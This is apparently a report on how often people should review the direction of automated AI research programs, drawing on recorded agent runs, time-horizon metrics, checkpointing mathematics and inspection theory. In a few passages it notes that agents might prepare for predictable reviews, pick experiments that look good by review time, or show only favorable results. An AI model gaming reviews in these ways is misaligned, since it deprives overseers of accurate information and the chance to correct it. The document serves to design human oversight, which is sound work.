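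Du and Chung added two mechanisms to discourage agents from drifting toward easy questions. An AI supervisor made each agent commit to its topic for at least 60 ticks and refused almost every request to switch earlier. The supervisor could not run experiments and was instructed not to suggest topics. Every 50 ticks, each agent also had to pause while GPT-5.5, acting as an outside human expert, assessed the agent's recent work.

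One task was to find out whether a game-playing program makes plans. With both mechanisms removed on this task, the share of the paper's 11 findings that agents recovered over three runs fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, a loss of about two findings. The average time an agent stayed on one topic fell from 67 ticks to 55.5. Agents without the mechanisms still worked out where the program stored information about its plans, but they were less likely to then test whether changing that information changed the plans.

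Some findings seem to require an agent to stay with a topic after the easy results have run out. The evidence is limited. Du and Chung never tested the supervisor and the self-assessment separately, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from agents switching topics. No human took part in the runs either. A human reviewer who understands the subject might refuse the bad switches and allow the good ones, which the AI supervisor was told not to do.

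Keeping an agent on its topic only helps if the topic is worth pursuing. An author of the original paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or a 2 out of 5. The agents had picked details that would reveal little about the main question even if settled.

A run can be corrected without dropping its topic. One agent had built a method for studying how the game-playing program kept track of walls and corridors, which had little to do with planning. After a self-assessment, it applied the same method to the boxes that the program had to push, which brought it back to the main question with very little earlier work lost. When people review a recorded run to find the point where they would have stepped in, they should also write down what they would have asked for, since "test this on real data" and "give up on this" would set the run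 back by very different amounts.

Most of Station's measured progress came early. Averaged over three tasks, its agents had recovered 61.2% of the published paper's findings by tick 100 and 62.7% by tick 300. The last 200 ticks may have produced other valuable results, which this score doesn't count. But people reviewing the run's direction at tick 100 would already have had plenty of results to discuss.

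### Estimating the rate from recorded runs

Published runs can show that going off course within hours is possible. They can't give the rate for a different program with its own model, question and workflow. For that, the people responsible can use their own recorded runs:

1. Collect runs that resemble the planned program in subject, model, workflow and speed. Take every such run from a given period, because the ones people remember are often the disasters.
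2. Give the log to someone qualified to direct the program. Show it in order, a day at a time, and hide everything that came later.
3. After each day, ask whether the reader would have changed the direction. Record the first point at which the answer is yes, and stop reading.
4. Add up the days from the start of each run to that point. For a run with no such point, add its full length.
5. Divide the number of runs in which the reader would have stepped in by this total.

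Suppose a team has records of eight seven-day runs. Someone reading them would have stepped in during five runs, on days 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, and never in the other three. Those five runs add up to 15 days before intervention, and the other three add 21, for a total of 36. The off-course rate is 5/36, or about 0.14 per day, which is about one wrong turn a week. With only five events, this estimate is uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.045 to 0.32 per day, or from about one wrong turn every three weeks to one every three days.

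The rate should count only the time before a reader would have stepped in, because a program that is already off course cannot go off course again. In the two runs from Kirgis and colleagues, a reader might have stepped in at hour 5 of one and hour 14 of the other. That would be two events in 19 hours, or about 2.5 per day. Dividing the same two events by the full twelve days gives 0.17 per day, which is fifteen times too low. Neither estimate is very reliable, since both runs were failures and the 95% interval around the higher one is about 0.3 to 7 per day. But a team that used 0.17 would plan for a wrong turn every six days, even though both agents made one within the first day.

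If people corrected a recorded run while it was under way, the count can restart from the correction. Otherwise the run can't be used to estimate when it would have gone off course again, because nobody knows what the agents would have done after a correction.

Some runs are off course from the beginning, like the Station proposals that the paper's author rated poorly. Each adds an event but no days to the calculation, which would inflate the rate. It's better to leave these runs out of the rate and report them separately, as a share of all runs. If two runs in ten start with a bad plan, people should review the plan before the agents begin, since later reviews can't prevent the mistake.

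If a team finds no point at which it would have stepped in, the rate of wrong turns may still be above zero, but the team can estimate an upper bound. If wrong turns happen at a constant rate of r per day, the chance of seeing none in t days is e^(−rt). That chance falls to 5% when rt is about 3, so after t days with no wrong turns, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/t per day.

At this level of confidence, thirty clean days therefore rule out only rates above 0.1 per day. A program with a rate of 0.1 has a 50% chance of going off course in any given week. To show at the same confidence that the weekly chance is below 10%, a team needs about 200 clean days. A single program would take more than six months to reach that total, but ten recorded runs of three clean weeks each would also be enough.

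The bound also applies only to wrong turns that the reader can recognize. If readers notice half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/t. Missed wrong turns are most worrying in conceptual research, where a reader may share the mistaken assumption behind them.

A reader who knows how a run ended will spot the wrong turn at an earlier point than anyone could have at the time, so it is essential to hide later results from readers. Anthropic did this when it compared model and human choices. It is harder with human readers, who may have worked on the project or heard how it ended.

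Two qualified readers will also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. People who judge the direction of an unfinished project have even less evidence to work with. A team should have two people read at least some runs separately, calculate a rate from each reader's answers, and plan with both rates. If one reader's rate is 0.1 and the other's is 0.3, the team learns more from that gap than from the average of 0.2.

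Reading the logs from the invented example's 36 days would take about 290 hours at the pace of the log analysis behind the two six-day runs. Good records can make this much faster. Safdar and Saadeldin required their agent to log each experiment in a fixed form: why it was worth running, what it was based on, exactly what changed, what it would cost and what happened. A person can read a hundred such entries in a day or two. Because the agent writes the entries itself, the reader should check a few against the code and raw results.

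An AI system could read the logs first and suggest where a person might have stepped in. The AI reviews of the two rejected papers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. But they listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and since both papers deserved rejection, the reviews don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good paper. An AI reader that finds fault with everything would report that every run went wrong on its first day. Before relying on one, a team should test it on runs that people judged to have stayed on course.

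Asking experts to guess the rate would take even less time, but expert guesses about agents have been unreliable in at least one case. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators before sharing any results. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents completed all of the engineering, leaving one software bug for people to fix.

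The rate at which runs go off course can be measured per day or per experiment. A rate per day only carries over to programs that run at a similar speed. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran one experiment at a time and averaged roughly one or two a day. The two-in-ten rule triggered a human review after 19 experiments and again after 37. The example program, with its 40 agents, finishes 37 experiments in less than three hours. If agents go off course after a certain number of decisions, the example program could need a review on its first afternoon. If they go off course because the world changes, such as when another team publishes the answer, calendar days are the better unit. A team can calculate both rates from the same runs and check which varies less between fast and slow programs.

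A single rate assumes that a run is as likely to go off course on day six as on day one. Both runs in the Kirgis study settled on their approach in the first 14 hours, while the ten-week run began with a long string of successes. With enough recorded runs, a team can calculate separate rates for the first day and for later days, dividing the events in each period by the days that runs spent on course in it. In the invented example, the reader stepped in once during the eight runs' first days (eight days in total) and four times in the remaining 28 days. The rates, 0.125 and 0.14 per day, are too close to suggest a change. If the first-day rate were much higher, the first review should come early, whatever the interval afterward.

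A new program has no recorded runs to base an estimate on. The simplest solution is for the team to review it daily for the first week or two and record each time whether the direction needed to change. The team can make its first estimate from these records and use it to calculate a review interval, as the next section explains.

### Can METR's time horizons stand in for this rate?

Reading logs is slow, but METR already has a widely used measure of how long AI agents can work before they fail. It gives AI models tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

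The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's horizon roughly implies a rate of failure. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length, and its 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. A model with a 50% horizon of h hours would then fail at a rate of 0.69/h per hour. Ord presented this as suggestive only and did not claim that the rate was precisely constant.

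The proposal makes a prediction that anyone can check. With a constant rate r, the 50% horizon is ln(2)/r and the 80% horizon is ln(1.25)/r. Dividing one by the other gives

0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32.

So every model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, whatever its rate of failure.

Measured 50% and 80% time horizons are further apart than they would be if the failure rate were constant. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. At a constant rate, the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half.

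Other researchers have fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, to results of this kind. Its shape parameter equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate appears to fall during a task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), one analysis found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The predicted ratio is 0.32 raised to the power of one over the shape, which gives 0.15 to 0.28 for the models and about 0.05 for humans. In 2026 Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates decline during a task.

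Even that conclusion may be too strong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a set of different tasks can't show how the risk changes within any one of them. Suppose that half the tasks are hard and agents fail them at a constant rate of 1 per hour, while the other half are easy and the rate is a constant 0.1 per hour. The measured rate across all tasks still falls from 0.45 per hour in the first hour to 0.12 in the fifth, because by then most of the surviving attempts are on easy tasks. The paper's remedy is to run the same task many times. Similarly, if wrong turns in recorded research runs seem to become rarer after the first day, the agents may be making fewer mistakes, or the badly chosen projects may have dropped out of the count.

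For planning reviews, the failed prediction is a smaller problem than what METR's tasks measure. The horizon is in human working time, while a review schedule is in the program's running time. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and 40 agents each do an hour's worth of human work per hour, around the clock. A constant rate would then imply 55 failures a day. That might be a fair count of failed tasks, but the program as a whole could not change direction that often.

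METR also records whether the agent had succeeded by the end of the task. An agent that made a serious mistake and corrected it counts as a success, and the score for a failed attempt doesn't show when the agent went wrong. METR's agents, like those in OpenAI's figures on completed tasks, were also given their tasks, while an agent in a research program chooses its own next task, often based on its last result.

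The two six-day runs show how far these abilities can differ. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with almost no technical help. They would probably have done well on many tasks with a clear test of success. But they abandoned their best ideas within hours, on evidence that the original authors thought far too weak.

A team that switches models should keep its old estimate of the off-course rate until it has read some of the new model's runs, even if the new model's horizon is twice as long. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the horizon halves the number of failures per hour of human work. But no measurements connect those failures to wrong turns in research, and teams may also give a better model more ambitious projects, which have more ways to go wrong. If the old estimate is too high, the team runs some extra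 reviews, at $2,000 each in the example, whereas wrongly halving it may lose the team another week of work.

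## Calculating an interval between reviews

People who have estimated how often a research program goes off course can use a simple model to calculate the review interval that minimizes the combined losses from reviewing and from unnoticed wrong turns. No published study seems to have tested this model on an automated research program, but engineers have used the same mathematics for machines and computers since the 1960s, and some of their tests also apply here.

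### The basic rule

Let c be the cost of one direction review, λ the off-course rate per day, w the money the program wastes per day while it is off course, and T the number of days between reviews.

Reviewing every T days costs c/T a day. Wrong turns happen about λ times a day. Each can come at any moment between two reviews, so on average it runs for half an interval before the next review and wastes wT/2. The total daily cost is therefore about

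c/T + λwT/2.

A longer interval makes reviews cheaper per day and wrong turns more expensive. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(λw)).

In the example program, a review costs $2,000 and a day off course wastes $10,000. Assume an off-course rate of 0.1 per day. Then

T = √(2 × 2,000 / (0.1 × 10,000)) = 2 days.

With a review every two days, reviews and wrong turns each cost $1,000 a day. Reviewing every day, or every four days, would raise the daily total from $2,000 to $2,500. The two-day schedule takes 35 of the reviewers' 60 hours a week. Each review covers 640 experiments, which leaves 56 seconds per experiment.

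Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied this trade-off in 1963 for machines whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects them. In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the same square root for computer jobs that crash and restart from their last saved state, called a checkpoint. In Young's problem the loss is the time since the last checkpoint, and in the inspection problem it is the time until the next check, but both average half an interval. For a computer he knew, where jobs ran for about 14.7 hours between failures and saving took 15 seconds, Young calculated an interval of 21 minutes.

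Research programs can have both problems at once, because the error is hidden and fixing it may require returning to an earlier state. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) analyzed this case for supercomputers in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. If a check finds an error and nobody can tell when it arose, the computer must redo everything since the last good check, so the loss is a whole interval instead of half. The best interval for the example program then falls to √(c/(λw)), or 1.4 days. If reviewers have a record of which experiments depend on which choices, they can keep the work done before the wrong turn and use the longer interval.

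Some costs make wrong turns more expensive without changing the best interval between reviews. If correcting the program takes a day after each wrong turn, that day is lost whether the reviewers find the problem early or late. A fixed delay between a review and its decision has the same effect. If reviewers read for 12 hours while the agents keep running, each wrong turn costs another $5,000, but the best interval is still two days.

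The rule also assumes that all work after a wrong turn depends on it, so the waste grows until someone notices. If the agents spread their work over unrelated ideas, the daily waste would be the same at any interval, and scheduled direction reviews would save nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a conceptual model of how many of an agent's actions people should review. If errors don't spread, people should review every action when the expected harm from one action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. For example, when the harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, in the model it is best to review about a fifth of the actions.

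### Missed problems and irreversible mistakes

Reviewers don't catch everything. If each review has an independent chance p of catching a wrong turn, it takes 1/p reviews on average to catch one. The first comes after half an interval and each later one after a full interval, for an average delay of T(1/p − 1/2). The best interval becomes

T = √(c / (λw(1/p − 1/2))).

If reviewers catch half of the problems each time, the best interval for the example program falls from 2 days to about 1.2, and the lowest possible cost rises from $2,000 a day to about $3,500.

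This version of the rule also shows when shorter, more frequent reviews are better, even though each one catches fewer problems. A ten-hour review every two days costs $2,000 a day in total if it catches every problem. A five-hour review every day takes the same 35 hours a week. It costs the same in total if it catches two thirds of the problems each time, and less if it catches more.

It is optimistic to assume that reviews miss wrong turns independently of each other. The conceptual memos, for example, all rest on one accepted premise. Suppose reviewers share the mistaken assumption behind half of all wrong turns and so overlook them at every review. More frequent reviews by the same people wouldn't catch these any sooner, so only the other half should count toward the interval, which becomes 2.8 days instead of 1.2. The money saved on reviews would be better spent on a reviewer from outside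 the team.

If reviews can miss problems, equal spacing is no longer exactly optimal. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives the exact solution for checks that take time and can fail, for any pattern of failures. But the people responsible for a research program rarely know p well enough for the extra precision to matter.

Irreversible mistakes raise w. Suppose that on each day the example program is off course, it has a 5% chance of making an irreversible mistake that costs $600,000. That adds 0.05 × $600,000 = $30,000 a day to the waste, so w becomes $40,000 and the rule gives an interval of one day. The reviewers don't have time to review that often.

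Prior approval is the better remedy. If it stops every such mistake, w goes back to $10,000 and the interval to two days. If reviewers recognize only 60% of the wrong steps beforehand, the remaining risk adds $12,000 a day, w is $22,000, and the interval is about 1.3 days. Approval still lowers the total cost, but the team has to account for the remaining risk when it schedules reviews.

### When the program speeds up

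Suppose the program runs at four times its original pace and so spends $40,000 a day. If agents go off course at a constant rate per decision, they also do so four times as often. Both λ and w quadruple, so their product under the root grows sixteenfold and the interval falls from two days to half a day. The program still spends $20,000 and runs 640 experiments between reviews.

If wrong turns instead come from outside events, λ stays at 0.1 and only w quadruples. The interval falls to one day, and $40,000 of work accumulates between reviews. A team that doesn't know which case applies can choose an interval between half a day and a day.

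When reviews block the agents, a faster pace shortens the interval less. Stopping all the agents for four hours during each review costs a sixth of a day's spending. At the original pace that is about $1,700, which raises the cost of a review to about $3,700 and the interval to 2.7 days. At four times the pace, the same halt costs about $6,700 and the interval is 1.0 days. The interval therefore falls by a factor of 2.6 instead of 4, and at the faster pace more than $40,000 of work accumulates between reviews.

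The team could instead let the agents do useful work during the review. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) models the equivalent problem in computing, using a number from 0 (none) to 1 (all) for how much work continues while the computer saves its state. If the agents in the example did half their normal work during the four hours, a review would cost about $2,800 and the interval at the original pace would be 2.4 days. The agents should not spend that time building on the choices under review, since the reviewers may reverse them.

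Leaving the interval alone while the program speeds up is expensive. After each review, the chance that the program is still on course after t days is e^(−λt). Averaging over the interval gives the share of time on course, and the rest is the wasted share:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

With reviews every two days, the program wastes 9% of its spending at the original pace and 31% at four times that pace. The waste rises from about $940 a day to about $12,500, or roughly thirteen times as much.

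The fourfold rise in the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents suggests that such changes of pace can happen within a single project. A team should therefore recalculate the interval whenever it updates its spending figures.

### The limit set by reviewers' time

The rule assumes the team can buy as many reviews as it needs at $2,000 each, but in practice only a few people can judge the work. Sixty hours a week of their time allows six ten-hour reviews, or one every 1.17 days. The calculated interval is two days at the original pace and shrinks in proportion to speed, so the example program can run at most about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.17) before the reviewers fall behind.

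The table assumes that the off-course rate rises with speed and that every review catches the problem.

| Speed | Calculated interval | Reviewer hours needed per week | Wasted share if reviews stay two days apart | Wasted share with no more than six reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2 days | 35 | 9% | 9% |
| 2× | 1 day | 70 | 18% | 11% |
| 4× | 12 hours | 140 | 31% | 20% |
| 8× | 6 hours | 280 | 50% | 35% |

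The real limit is lower, because the reviewers also approve irreversible steps and check individual results. If that work takes 20 hours a week, they have time for only four reviews, and the program can run at most 1.14 times as fast as it does now. If reviewers catch only half of the problems, reviewing at the calculated interval of about 1.2 days already takes all 60 hours, so the program cannot speed up.

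When the team can't do as many reviews as it needs, another reviewer can be worth far more than they cost. At four times the pace and six reviews a week, a seventh review would cost $2,000 and prevent about $7,000 of waste. If the team can't find another qualified person, it can shorten each review, provided the two-thirds condition above is met, or slow the program down. Buying more computing makes the problem worse, although the extra experiments will look like progress on activity charts.

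The model leaves out the on-course work lost by slowing down. At four times the pace and six reviews a week, the program does about $32,000 of on-course work a day, against roughly $9,000 at the original pace. A team that mainly wants to finish early may reasonably accept a wasted share of 20%, but a team concerned about what a program might do while off course should be less willing to.

### How well the assumptions hold

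People have tested a calculated schedule of checks at least once, though on very short tasks. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues had 48 participants supervise a simulated AI agent that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Each task took 8 to 16 steps, and the agent's accuracy was 87.5% to 93% per step. A model compared the time people needed for a check with the time they would lose to an undetected error, and used this to choose when the agent should stop and ask. The average time per task was 229 seconds with this schedule and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end.

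The calculated checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Zhou and colleagues compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so the experiment shows that some checks along the way are better than none, but not that the calculated number was best. In simulations, the schedule matched or slightly beat the best of the other frequencies they tried. They had also set the agent's accuracy themselves, while a research team has to estimate it.

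**The off-course rate may not be constant.** This seems to matter little for a fixed schedule over many failures. In *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, El-Sayed and Schroeder tested Young's formula on 23,600 failures recorded over nearly ten years on 20 supercomputer systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The failure rate was not constant, and on some systems it varied greatly. Even so, the time lost with Young's interval was in most cases within 2% of the time lost with the best fixed interval, which they found by trying every length. But these results average over thousands of failures that everyone noticed at once, and a research program may take only three or four wrong turns in total.

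If the rate changes predictably, the interval can change with it. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* describes checks by their density, the number per day, which can vary over time. When the loss grows steadily until someone finds the failure, the same square-root rule applies at each moment, using the current rate. If the example program's rate were 0.5 on the first day and 0.1 afterward, the first review would come after about 21 hours and later ones every two days.

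A harder problem is that nobody knows at the start which runs are healthy. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a stronger AI model check a weaker one's work on 300 software bugs, every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Without checks, the weaker model had fixed 145 of the bugs and failed on 155. On those 155, it succeeded 24% of the time with checks every 3 steps and 14% with checks every 15. The 145 it had already fixed needed few checks. These were AI monitors on short coding tasks, so the step counts don't show how often people should review research. But the results suggest that an average rate can hide two kinds of run that need different intervals.

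The saving from telling them apart may be modest, though. Suppose half of a team's programs have an off-course rate of 0.02 and half have 0.18. Reviewing the first kind every 4.5 days and the second every 1.5 days costs about $1,800 a day per program on average, against $2,000 for reviewing them all every two days. That saves only 11%, even if the team knows for certain which kind each program is.

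**One wrong turn may make another more likely, even after a review.** The model assumes that a review puts the program back on course and that the risk of going off course is then the same as before. Young doubted this even for computers, writing that failures tend to cluster "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed ...". El-Sayed and Schroeder found that on some systems a failure was 3.7 times as likely in the week after a network failure as in an average week. If a research program were that much more likely to go off course after a correction, the next review should come after about one day instead of two.

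The schedule could also change how the agents work. Reviewers who meet the agents often may clarify the goal each time, which would lower the off-course rate. Agents that have to show something every two days may favor experiments that finish in that time, which would raise the rate. Agents may also prepare for reviews they can predict, and one response is to hold reviews at random times. A team can detect these effects only by changing the interval and counting wrong turns again.

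**The costs may be uncertain.** El-Sayed and Schroeder consider the time needed to save a checkpoint easier to estimate than the failure rate, because people can measure it in test runs. The cost of a review is also easy to measure, but it may depend on the interval, since there is less to read after a short one. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each check under the calculated schedule took 38% less time than a check at the end of the task. Only the fixed part of a review's cost affects the best interval. If five of the ten hours go to preparation and discussion, and the other five to reading two days of experiments, only the $1,000 for preparation and discussion counts, and the interval falls to 1.4 days.

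*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less carefully when they are asked for approval too often or under time pressure. If this applies here, p would fall as T gets shorter, and the calculation would give a longer interval than the rule does.

The cost of a day off course, w, is harder to measure. If half of the off-course work remains useful, as code or as negative results, w is $5,000 and the interval is 2.8 days. If a lost day matters far more than the money spent on it, as it may for safety research with a deadline, w could be $40,000 and the interval one day. People should agree on w before they calculate the interval, because reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of eight.

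Reviewing may do harm. *An optimal choice problem for a set of checking procedures* (1992) models a check that can introduce a fault into a sound item. Wang and colleagues may have observed such harm. Of the 145 bugs that the weaker model had fixed alone, it failed to fix 17 under the least favorable schedule of checks. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a model that fixes a bug once doesn't always fix it again.

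For a research program, the effect of reviewers' mistakes on the best interval depends on the kind of mistake. If reviewers sometimes send a sound program off course and reverse the mistake at the next review, each mistake wastes one interval. Halving the interval doubles the number of mistakes but halves the waste from each, so the best interval doesn't change. If reviewers sometimes permanently abandon a good line of work, the expected loss adds to c, the cost of each review. A 5% chance per review of abandoning a line worth $40,000 adds $2,000 to c and lengthens the best interval from 2 days to 2.8.

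### If the off-course rate is wrong

The off-course rate is likely to be the most uncertain input. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 per day and the team believes it is 0.01. The rule then gives an interval of 6.3 days, and the total cost is about $3,500 a day, 74% more than the $2,000 it would be with the correct rate. If the team instead believes the rate is 1 per day, it reviews every 15 hours. The cost is again 74% higher, but most of it comes from reviews, and the team would also need 111 reviewer hours a week.

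A tenfold error in the rate causes only a threefold error in the interval because the rate is under a square root. If the estimated rate is wrong by a factor of k in either direction, the total cost rises by a factor of (√k + 1/√k)/2.

| Error in the off-course rate | Error in the interval | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 6% |
| 5 times | 2.2 times | 34% |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 74% |
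| 100 times | 10 times | 405% |

The same figures apply to errors in w, because w multiplies λ in the formula. They also agree with the supercomputer records. When El-Sayed and Schroeder used a time between failures in Young's formula that was wrong by a factor of two, the waste rose by 5% to 10%.

The table overstates the cost of long intervals, because a program can't waste more than it spends. With the exact wasted share, the 6.3-day interval costs about 50% more than the best one. That makes reviewing too rarely look cheaper than reviewing too often, but only if w is right. If the team has overlooked a kind of irreversible mistake, a long interval exposes the program to much larger losses.

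This tolerance means that a rough estimate from recorded runs is often good enough. The eight invented runs gave an off-course rate of 0.14 per day, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 0.32. The rule gives a review interval of 1.7 days for the estimate, and 3.0 and 1.1 days for the two ends of the range. If the team reviews every 1.7 days and the true rate is at either end, the total cost is at most 16% above the minimum. If two readers of the same logs estimate rates of 0.1 and 0.3, their review intervals are 2 days and 1.2 days. Reviewing every 1.5 days keeps the cost within 4% of the minimum, whichever reader is right.

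But Young's formula fails when wrong turns come so fast that several would fit into one interval. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, compared it with a fuller formula for a computer that takes five minutes to save its state. With a day between failures, Young's formula gives 120 minutes between saves and Daly's gives 117. With 15 minutes between failures, they give about 12 minutes and 9, and in Daly's simulations the predictions of total running time from Young's simpler model failed completely.

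The corresponding correction for research reviews goes the other way. Minimizing the cost of reviews plus the exact wasted share gives the condition

1 − (1 + λT)e^(−λT) = cλ/w.

At a rate of 0.1 per day, the exact condition gives an interval of 2.1 days, close to the simple rule's two. At 2.5 per day, the rate suggested by the two six-day runs that settled within hours, the simple rule gives about 10 hours and the exact condition about 16. Even with reviews every 16 hours, the program would waste more than half of its spending, and the reviews would cost another $3,000 a day.

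Above a rate of 5 per day, no review interval satisfies the condition. The program would stay on course for less than five hours after each review and do less than $2,000 of useful work, which is less than the review costs. People should change the agents, the workflow or the question before they run such a program again.

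## Scheduling reviews by calendar time or by compute spent

The example program spends $10,000 a day, so reviewing it at the calculated two-day interval means reviewing it after every $20,000 of spending. If the pace of spending changes, the two schedules differ, and the team has to choose between them.

### What a date guarantees

Scheduling reviews by date makes it easier to get reviewers, because a review takes ten hours of senior researchers' time, which is hard to find at short notice but easy to reserve weeks ahead. It also limits how long a program can run without anyone looking at it, even when little is happening. If a storage failure leaves the agents waiting, they use almost no compute and finish no experiments, so a schedule based on compute or results would not trigger a review. Such a schedule could also miss changes outside the program, such as a rival team publishing the answer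 while the agents are idle.

Scheduling reviews by date doesn't limit how much work the agents do between them. If the team doubles the number of agents from 40 to 80 just after a review, the next one covers $40,000 of work instead of $20,000, and the reviewers have 28 seconds per experiment instead of 56.

People also don't work every second day. Suppose the team reviews on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, which leaves gaps of two, two and three days. A wrong turn is more likely to fall in a longer gap, and on average it then waits half of that gap. The average wait is therefore the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the length of the week:

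(4 + 4 + 9) / 14 = 1.21 days.

Three evenly spaced reviews a week would give an average wait of 1.17 days. Compared with that schedule, the weekend gap costs the example program about $50 a day at an off-course rate of 0.1 per day. The gap matters more when reviews are frequent. With one every weekday, the average wait is 0.93 days, against 0.70 with five evenly spaced reviews a week. A team can reduce the cost by running fewer agents on Saturday and Sunday.

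### Five years between reviews

Some of the evidence that long intervals between reviews help research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, appoints individual scientists, usually for five years, and is lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, funds specific projects. Its grants typically last about three years, and scientists whose projects fail have trouble renewing them.

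HHMI chooses people who are already outstanding, so comparing them with average scientists would prove little. Azoulay and colleagues started with the 73 HHMI investigators who were appointed between 1993 and 1995 and stayed in the program voluntarily, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields who still needed NIH grants. They dropped 49 scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group. They then gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled the HHMI scientists' and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

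In the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number of papers among the 1% most cited. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in failures is hard to explain if HHMI merely picked future stars, but it fits the idea that the scientists took bigger risks.

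The benefit appeared only four or five years after appointment. For the first three years, the two groups published at about the same rate, so a funder comparing them at year three would have seen no reason to prefer the longer interval.

HHMI ended about 15% of its scientists' appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. A scientist's recent output predicted whether they kept their appointment at the second review, but not at the first. The reviews were also short. HHMI scientists published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, and the reviewers asked to see five.

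NIH reviewers could be wrong about direction as well. In 1980 they advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into that project, and by 1984 the method was working. The reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. This is a single case, which people retell because it ended well.

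Two problems make it hard to apply any of this to AI agents. First, HHMI scientists had more money, better feedback, two years of further funding if HHMI dropped them, and the freedom to change topic without asking anyone, as well as a longer review interval. The study can't separate the effect of the interval from the rest, and HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar of funding than the others. Second, scientists weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the jury may have picked people who were about to branch out anyway.

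The other obstacle is that agents don't face the career risk that makes scientists cautious. A scientist who will lose her laboratory after two failed years has a reason to choose a safe project, but a reviewer who ends an agent's line of work can start it on another within the hour. Two parts of the finding may still carry over. Reviewers can end a slow project regardless of the researcher's motives, and agents instructed to show progress at every review may choose experiments that will look good by then. Neither justifies a five-year wait or its equivalent in agent-hours, which nobody knows how to calculate.

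HHMI's lenient first review is easier to copy. A team can review a new line of work every two days and still require an unusually strong reason to end it in the first week. It can also ask to see only a few results, but the reviewers should choose them. Agents picking their own five best results would probably leave out the unchecked decision that all five depend on.

### Fixed dates or surprise

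A team that reviews every two days on average can schedule the reviews on fixed dates or at random. The purest random schedule is memoryless, meaning that the chance of a review in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was.

Unpredictable reviews cost more than reviews on a fixed schedule. With a fixed interval T, a wrong turn goes unreviewed for T/2 on average. With memoryless timing and the same average interval, it goes unreviewed for T on average, because the expected time to the next review is always T, however long ago the last one was. In the example program, this raises the cost of wrong turns from $1,000 to $2,000 a day if the average interval stays the same. Reviewing more often reduces the added cost. The best average interval for random reviews is 1.4 days, compared with 2 days for fixed ones, and the total cost is about $2,830 a day, compared with $2,000.

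Random schedules also produce long gaps between reviews. If reviews come every two days on average, about one gap in 33 lasts longer than a week, or roughly one every two months.

The theory of inspection games, which studies an inspector and someone who would rather not comply when nobody is looking, explains when unpredictable reviews are worth the trouble. Suppose a restaurant saves $50 a day by not cleaning its kitchen and loses $1,000 if an inspector finds it dirty. If the inspector announces a visit every week, the owner cleans on the day of the visit and saves $300 on the other six. If the visits are random and come every 14 days on average, a dirty kitchen costs the owner about $71 a day in expected penalties. That is more than the $50 saved, so the owner cleans every day instead of once a week, with half as many visits.

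*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out the best inspection schedule for a firm whose quality changes over time, partly through luck and partly through effort that nobody else can see. The firm's income depends on its reputation, and a regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals its true quality. If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, it does best to inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at any moment. If it mainly wants to know the firm's quality so that it can make better decisions, it does best to inspect at regular intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one teaches it little.

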